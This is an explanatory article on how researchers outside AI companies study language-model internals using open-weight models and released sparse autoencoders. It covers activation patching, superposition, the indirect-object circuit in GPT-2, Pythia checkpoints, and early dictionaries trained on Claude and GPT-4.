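# Open-weight models and released sparse autoencoders in interpretability research outside AI companies

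## What outside researchers can do with a model's weights

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Those computations depend on the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and a large language model has billions of them. The company that trains a model decides whether to share its weights. Some companies publish them, while others keep them private and sell access to the model as a text service. Outside researchers, meaning academics, independent researchers, non-profits and start-ups that did not train the model they want to study, can examine only the parts of it that someone has released.

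### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Its last step turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The steps in between are called layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 of them.

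Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this middle part in terms that much of the field has adopted. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks compute something from the stream and add the result back to it:

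new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's first vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, and a researcher can examine these contributions one at a time. The MLP output is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream. The matrix W₁ maps the stream to a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately (the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the long vector is a neuron. The vectors a model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt, activations change with every word.

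### An experiment that needs the weights

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know where in the network the city comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the standard method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP block, with the saved Louvre version. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the swap for every layer shows where that information sits.

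The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts of the model that track the sentence's language, not those that track the landmark. Inserting a correct activation into a run that would otherwise go wrong tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while inserting a wrong activation into a correct run tests whether the answer depends on the one it replaced. The two tests can give different results. Some models, for example, contain backup attention heads that take over when another head fails, so breaking the main head reduces performance less than its importance would suggest. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

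In an intervention, researchers change an activation or a weight and observe the output. They use interventions to find circuits, which are the sets of model parts, and the links between them, that produce a particular behaviour. A text service doesn't allow interventions. A user who asks a chatbot about the Colosseum can see the answer but not which layer supplied it. Changing an activation means overwriting a vector partway through a computation, so researchers must either run the model themselves or persuade whoever runs it to give them access to its internals.

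### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of this in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer, a description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. A fully open model also comes with its training data, its training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open existing models.

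They find three problems with drawing scientific conclusions from closed models. One is that a product can change while its name stays the same. On one test of recognising primes, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

A chat product contains more than a language model, which creates a credit-assignment problem. Hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator may be responsible for what the user observes.

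A service that returns only generated text also restricts the information available to researchers. For example, to test a model's understanding that a camper could stuff an old sweater with leaves, but not water, to make a pillow, a researcher would compare the probabilities the model assigns to "leaves" and "water." The service does not supply those probabilities.

A willing company could solve the first two problems by keeping old versions available and offering the model on its own. Michaelov and colleagues therefore judge behavioural work on closed models possible "only in principle". They judge mechanistic work impossible, which follows almost directly from the definition of a closed model, though the obstacle is more a commercial choice than a technical limit. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, already lets scientists inspect the internal states of open-weight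 models running on its machines. A company could in theory offer the same access to a model whose weights it kept secret, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does.

One objection to studying open-weight models is that the most capable models may be closed, so the results may not apply to them. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a claim about a closed model's abilities is itself unreliable unless someone has dealt with the three problems. They accept closed models as proof that some system can do a task, and as the right subject for research on how products affect their users. Their reply is fair, but outside researchers still cannot check whether a careful result about a weaker open model holds for a stronger closed one.

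### What weights alone leave out

Even with the weights, Michaelov and colleagues consider mechanistic work possible only "sometimes". The Colosseum experiment shows why, since it may reveal which block supplies "Rome" but not which training documents put the fact there. Finding out when the mechanism formed requires checkpoints, and finding out whether it would appear again or is an accident of one training run requires several runs from different random starting points. Undisclosed data also weakens simple tests, because a model may have seen the test questions during training. The report on the fully open model family *Instella* (2025) adds that when the data is undisclosed, outsiders cannot reproduce a model, can hardly audit it for such contamination, and cannot study how the mix of training data affects its performance.

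*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the long first phase of training on bulk text. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. Part of that gap is due to the grouping itself, which was based partly on access to data and code. Of the open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the training corpus, five explained how the developer had acquired the text, and none provided the training code or enough information to rebuild the data. Newer releases do not reliably disclose more. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent breakdown.

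Fully open models avoid most of this. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) present two such models from a Swiss public project, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, released with their data, code, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. They say that fully open models are increasingly rare and still less capable than open-weight ones. Outside researchers therefore often have to choose between a better-documented model and a more capable one.

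### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers who have a model's weights can see every activation, but that doesn't tell them what the activations mean. The natural first step is to look at neurons one by one and note what activates each one. Some respond to a single recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

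*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave an explanation of how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and this explanation shaped the tools of the following years. Its experiments used networks small enough to understand completely. In one, a network had to store five features of its input in a vector of two numbers. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network that keeps all five features must let their directions overlap, and reading one feature then picks up some noise from the others. If each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together and the noise does little harm. When the features were rare, the toy networks did store more of them than they had dimensions.

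The superposition hypothesis holds that language models do this on a vast scale, storing far more concepts than a layer has dimensions, each as a direction nearly perpendicular to the rest. A neuron is a single axis of that space, so it would respond to many concepts and look polysemantic. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons, and that the methods built on the idea can find interpretable features even without superposition, so their success does not prove it. By autumn 2026, researchers openly disputed the neuron-level evidence. Cammarata argued that the field had misread the classic cases, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

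### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present on any one token, then it should be possible to learn a list of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it takes an activation x and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

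x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces one number for each entry in the list. These entries are called latents, and there are many more of them than x has numbers. Most of the values in f(x) should be zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by its value and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

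loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The penalty may be the number of non-zero values in f(x), known as L0, or the sum of their absolute values, known as L1. Early SAEs used L1 because L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

As a toy example, let x = (3, 4), and let the SAE have three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no decoder offset. Two simple ways to rebuild x exactly are to add three of the first direction to four of the second, or to take five of the third. The first way has an L0 penalty of 2 and an L1 penalty of 7, and the second has penalties of 1 and 5, so either penalty favours the single latent. If the third direction represents a concept, the latent's activation of 5 marks x as a strong instance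 of that concept.

The encoder still has to compute that answer. Suppose it scores each latent by multiplying x by the latent's direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. Its output then depends on σ.

| Rule for σ | f(x) | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, offset of −4 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| TopK, K = 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |

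ReLU lets every positive score through, so an offset large enough to zero out the two unwanted latents also reduces the wanted one. A trained ReLU encoder would do better because it can also adjust its weights, but the L1 penalty still pushes the wanted latent below its correct value. With λ = 1, setting the third latent to 4.5 instead of the correct 5 adds 0.25 in error but lowers the penalty from 5 to 4.5, so the total loss falls from 5 to 4.75. Barez and colleagues call this bias "shrinkage".

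TopK keeps the K highest scores unchanged and sets the others to zero, so the designer fixes the maximum number of active latents per token in advance. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps only scores above it, unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Training the thresholds requires an approximate gradient, for the same reason that a count is hard to train on. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning. They warn that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful.

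In practice, SAEs have thousands of latents or more, and researchers describe them by their width (the number of latents) and their average L0 (the average number of latents active per token). Training does not label the latents, so researchers collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and propose a label. They should then test the label by removing the latent to see whether the concept disappears from the model's output, or by forcing it on to see whether the concept appears. A latent that seems to stand for a concept is usually called a feature.

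### Transcoders

An SAE describes the contents of a vector at one point in the model, but doesn't explain how an MLP block turned its input into its output. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but learns to predict the block's output from its input x. The trained transcoder is a sparse imitation of the block. A variant called the skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to the prediction, so that a matrix handles the linear part of the computation and the latents can specialise in the rest.

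Transcoders suit the study of circuits. McDougall and colleagues explain that if a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer becomes linear, and the researcher can express it as a single number. A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea by letting each latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

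### A dictionary is a separate object

An SAE's list of directions is often called a dictionary, and a published collection of SAEs or transcoders covering many layers of a model is a dictionary set. A model download doesn't include one, so someone has to run the model over a large body of text and train an SAE on the activations from each layer of interest. McDougall and colleagues, who work at Google, call comprehensive sets costly compared with simpler methods of reading or steering a model. Their size is probably one reason. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. An SAE with 65,536 latents for one layer has about 537 million weights in its two matrices, and a set covering every layer has about 17 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself.

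A researcher also cannot use a dictionary made for another model. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The directions in one model's stream therefore need not correspond to those in another's, even if both models hold the same information.

A model does not fully determine which features an SAE learns from it. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and that the frequent and clear ones are the most stable. Two groups that each train an SAE on the same model may therefore describe it in different terms, while groups that use the same published set can at least check each other's findings latent by latent. Whoever publishes the set that others adopt also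 chooses the layers, width and sparsity for them. Because an SAE takes a model's activations as input, outsiders who received the SAE of a closed model could not run it without access to those activations.

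## GPT-2 and Pythia as the standard subjects, 2019 to 2023

For several years, most outside research on circuits in language models used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four stages during 2019. By OpenAI's timeline, it released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, a 355-million version in May and a 774-million version in August. It held back the largest version at first because of the risk of misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this sensible, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

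Outsiders now had the final weights of four models that differed mainly in size, but not the training data or any earlier checkpoints.

### Why the smallest version became the usual subject

By 2022 anyone could download much larger models, such as BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research project called BigScience. But most circuit research stayed with GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version, largely because it was cheaper to run. At four bytes per weight, GPT-2 small takes up half a gigabyte, so it runs on one ordinary graphics processor (GPU) or even a laptop. At two bytes per weight, BLOOM takes up about 350 gigabytes, more than four of the largest GPUs of the time could hold.

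Circuit research also needs many runs. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and a researcher may want to test every link from one head to another in a later layer. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 9,500 such links. BLOOM, with 70 layers of 112 heads, has about 30 million, and each run takes roughly 1,400 times as much computation as a run of GPT-2 small.

TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda first published as EasyTransformer in 2022, reduced the labour of running experiments. It loads a released model and gives each of its activations a standard name, so a researcher can save or overwrite any activation with a few lines of code, and can often move an experiment to another model by changing the model's name.

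### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known result on GPT-2 small came from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

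GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of over 100,000 generated sentences. The right name's lead averaged 3.56, and a lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

At every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies into the current token's residual stream. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens whose keys match best.

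Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. It overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes, rather than for everything downstream as ordinary activation patching does, so it can isolate the direct effect of one head on another. For each sentence, the researchers made a second version with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They then ran the model on the original sentence, replaced one head's output along a single route with its output from the second version, and measured how much Mary's lead over John shrank.

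They began with the direct routes from each head to the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) caused a large drop. These heads attended mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy almost any name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Two other heads instead lowered the score of the name they attended to.

Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four together, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John". Tracing the circuit back another step, they found heads that act at the second "John" and detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

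| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
| Induction | The second "John" | Uses the previous-token record to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Reads the signal and steers the name movers away from "John" |
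| Name mover | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises her score |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers her score |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Copies "Mary" if the name movers fail |

The repetition signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on turned out to be mostly the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When the researchers patched in signals from sentences where the repeated name first appeared somewhere else, the model's preference for "Mary" fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, the preference hardly changed.

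### How much the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with unrelated names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is repeated. With only the circuit's heads intact, the model gave "Mary" a lead of 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

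The 87 per cent is weaker support than it seems. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model's score, missing it by only 0.1. A circuit can therefore match the model's performance while leaving out parts that the model can use. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the backup heads compensated, and Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent. The researchers suspected that these backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. If so, models trained without dropout might not have them.

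A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original lead. The circuit also describes only attention. The MLP blocks ran normally throughout, and the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

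The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it was 0.4 per cent. They conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

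Once the circuit was public, the task became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used GPT-2 small and the same task, partly because its results could be compared with earlier findings. The circuit's familiarity now makes it harder to test AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to discover the circuit may only be recalling it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, GPT-5 described the circuit's main classes of head from memory, although it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

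### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI also went back to GPT-2 when it tried to automate the labelling of neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) applied GPT-4 to GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Then, given only the explanation and some text, it predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. Each explanation's score measured how well the predictions followed the real activations, with 1 as a perfect match.

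OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. A low score can mean that GPT-4 explained the neuron badly, or that no short explanation exists because the neuron is polysemantic.

Outsiders could check the high scores too, because the neurons belonged to a public model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron activates on all text about the stated concept and on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

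Researchers kept using the method after these results because they could also apply it to SAE latents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with its own version of the method and Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Induction heads in Anthropic's own models

Companies could study models that outsiders could not obtain. The indirect-object circuit includes induction heads, which Anthropic researchers had described in 2021. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's score. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head predicts B.

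In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 of Anthropic's models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at predicting repeats of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

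Induction heads and in-context learning could emerge together without one causing the other, so the researchers also ran interventions. A one-layer model normally can't form induction heads, because they depend on a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, the one-layer model showed the same jump in in-context learning. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

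Olsson and colleagues had no removal tests for their full-scale models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each to compare over time. They therefore called their evidence for large models correlational, and noted that other kinds of multi-layer attention head might form in the same period.

Researchers outside AI companies have since tested the role of induction heads by removing them from open models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. These results support a major role for induction heads in this task, though other mechanisms may also contribute in the largest model.

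The work also gave a reason not to generalise too quickly from GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some of GPT-2's induction heads find the right token by calculating with positions. Anthropic's models could not do this because they do not add position information to the residual stream. Induction heads can therefore work differently in two models that show the same behaviour.

### Pythia

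Researchers could not use GPT-2 to study how a circuit forms during training, because OpenAI had published only the finished models. EleutherAI built the Pythia suite to fill this gap (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The suite has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the full collection and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, for a total of 16 models.

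All the models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The team saved the weights before training, at ten early steps (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and then every 1,000 steps, which gives 154 checkpoints per model. Of the other public suites Biderman and colleagues compared, none offered more than 30 checkpoints for all its models. They also released a tool that reconstructs the exact text used at each training step.

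Pythia's developers valued consistency above performance. For example, they used the same batch size for every model, although small models were usually trained with smaller batches. They reported no loss of performance from this, and found that Pythia performed about as well as OPT, a suite of similarly sized models from Meta.

The Pythia paper includes three case studies that could not have been done with a single finished model. In one, the researchers went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the rest with the same text, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The retrained models chose stereotyped pronouns less often, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Since only the pronouns in the text had changed, they must have caused the difference. Comparing two models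 trained on different text collections could not have established this.

In another study, Biderman and colleagues tested whether models memorise text seen late in training more than text seen early. They gave the models 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly over the training run, so moving sensitive text to the start would not keep a model from memorising it. In the third study, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about facts that appeared often in the training text, but only after about 65,000 steps.

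All three studies measured outputs, so they show the value of open data and checkpoints more than they explain any mechanism. Pythia soon became a standard subject for mechanistic work too, and researchers trained some of the early SAEs on it and GPT-2.

### Whether circuits persist through training and across sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used Pythia to test whether findings about small models also hold for larger ones. They studied four simple tasks, including indirect-object identification. Testing every link by patching would have been too slow, so they used a method that estimates the importance of all links from a fixed number of runs. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

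Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared in most of them soon after 2 billion tokens, which matched Anthropic's finding on its private models. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the indirect-object task.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each stage of the circuit depended on the one before it, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These dependencies stayed stable through training and were similar across model sizes. A map of which heads perform each step may therefore go out of date as training continues,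 even though the description of the procedure still holds.

The circuits did not match exactly. Of the models that could do the task, only the smallest had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Heads of the type that lowered Mary's score in GPT-2 lowered John's in the Pythia models, which helped them do the task. Larger models tended to have circuits with more parts. Tigges and colleagues left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because of cost, and warned that harder tasks, which allow more than one procedure, might give different results.

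*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) questioned whether models should be compared by size. Venkatesh used TransformerLens to remove heads one at a time from Pythia and from Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the number of heads Venkatesh had to remove to cut performance on each task by 80 per cent.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequences | Recall of facts |
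|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ from each other far more than models of different sizes within either family do. Venkatesh attributes this to the design of the attention blocks. Each head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them to save memory. Most recent frontier models use a similar design, and Venkatesh concludes that large modern models may be easier to analyse than researchers had assumed.

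The evidence for that conclusion is weak. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and only matched models with and without shared keys could isolate the cause. The counting may also exaggerate the contrast, because knocking out one shared set of keys and values disrupts six or seven Qwen heads at once. The Pythia models could barely do the indirect-object task in this test, rating the right name less than twice as likely as the wrong one (a logit difference of 0.29 to 0.55). For fact recall in the smallest Qwen model, the paper reports one removal in its results table but eight in its text.

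In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. Every later layer builds on that one, so removing the head may damage the model's processing of text in general. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in the instruction-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five sentences, and the only head common to all five was in layer 25 of 28. Five sentences are too few to settle where the circuit is, but the result suggests that the answer depends on the method.

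### OLMo and Olmicro

Researchers need more suites like Pythia for matched comparisons. Pythia's main fully open successor is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. *OLMo* (2024) released the first model with its training data, training and evaluation code, checkpoints and logs. Ai2 wanted a capable model that was also open, while EleutherAI had designed Pythia as a controlled experiment.

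On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, which is much closer to Pythia. It has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that share an architecture and training recipe. Ai2 also published checkpoints from throughout training, code, logs and shorter experiments with the architecture. It said Pythia had been very useful but language models had changed substantially since 2023.

The Olmicro models are hybrids, which usually means another kind of layer replaces some of the attention layers. That makes them more like some recent models and less like GPT-2, so researchers will have to check whether circuits described in terms of attention heads appear in them. The largest Olmicro model is also smaller than the largest Pythia model, so the suite can't extend the comparison to larger sizes.

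### A circuit in Chinchilla

In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same methods on Chinchilla, a much larger, unreleased model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied its ability to answer multiple-choice questions by naming the right letter, which smaller models in the same family could not do. Chinchilla named the right letter 68 per cent of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. Even when the question only asked which option matched a given word, the smaller model did no better than chance.

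The standard tools worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 parts (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) that accounted for 80 per cent of the direct positive effect on the right letter. Patching them recovered most of the model's performance. The most informative were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads supplied them with information from the text of the right answer.

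Understanding what the correct letter heads represent proved harder. They seemed to carry a general idea of position in a list, such as "third item", but part of what they represent is specific to the usual letters. When random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the simplified account of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. It also remained unexplained why the two parts with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller effect once the researchers counted indirect routes.

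Lieberum and colleagues described their results as noisy and sometimes contradictory, and the work as labour-intensive. They left most of the earlier part of the circuit unexplored. They also depended on DeepMind colleagues who adapted the company's systems to allow interventions in the model, and no outsider could repeat or continue the study.

Pythia could not have replaced Chinchilla here, because researchers cannot find the circuit for a task in a model too small to do it. Lieberum and colleagues thought the ability appeared only at 70 billion parameters because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is inherently hard. Later open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters choose the right letter well above chance, so outside researchers can now look for a similar circuit in a model that fits on one GPU.

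## The first large dictionaries, trained on Claude and GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

In autumn 2023, two groups reported within weeks of each other that SAEs could find interpretable features in language models. A team of outside researchers used EleutherAI's Pythia models, and Anthropic used a tiny model of its own. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with millions of latents on their commercial models, and nobody outside the two companies could run those SAEs.

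### Two small experiments

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of the 70- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. They measured how interpretable their latents were with the automated scoring that OpenAI had applied to explanations of GPT-2's neurons. On average, SAE latents scored higher than single entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. Absolute scores were also modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match.

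A second experiment used the indirect-object task. The researchers took a prompt that named Alice and Bob and ended with "Alice gave a snack to", so that the answer was "Bob", and a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then edited the model's activations on the first prompt, a few latents at a time, until its predictions resembled those for the second. They needed fewer edits with SAE latents than with directions from principal component analysis, so the latents isolated the relevant information more precisely.

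Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October 2023. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the MLP activations of a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, and examined one SAE with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the one that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second transformer trained from a different random starting point, the researchers found a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. They had chosen the Arabic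 latent and a few others like it as examples because such latents were easy to test.

At this stage, outside researchers were studying larger models than Anthropic was. Bricken and colleagues cited the outside work as a reason to expect their own result to hold in models with more layers. But Anthropic used far more data. It trained on 8 billion activations, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million for the dictionaries in their indirect-object experiment.

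### Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, on 4 March 2024. On 21 May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three SAEs trained on it, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The largest was 256 times as wide as Anthropic's largest from October 2023. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia paper, was now at Anthropic and co-wrote this one.

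All three SAEs read the residual stream halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream takes less compute to work with than the longer vector inside an MLP block. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

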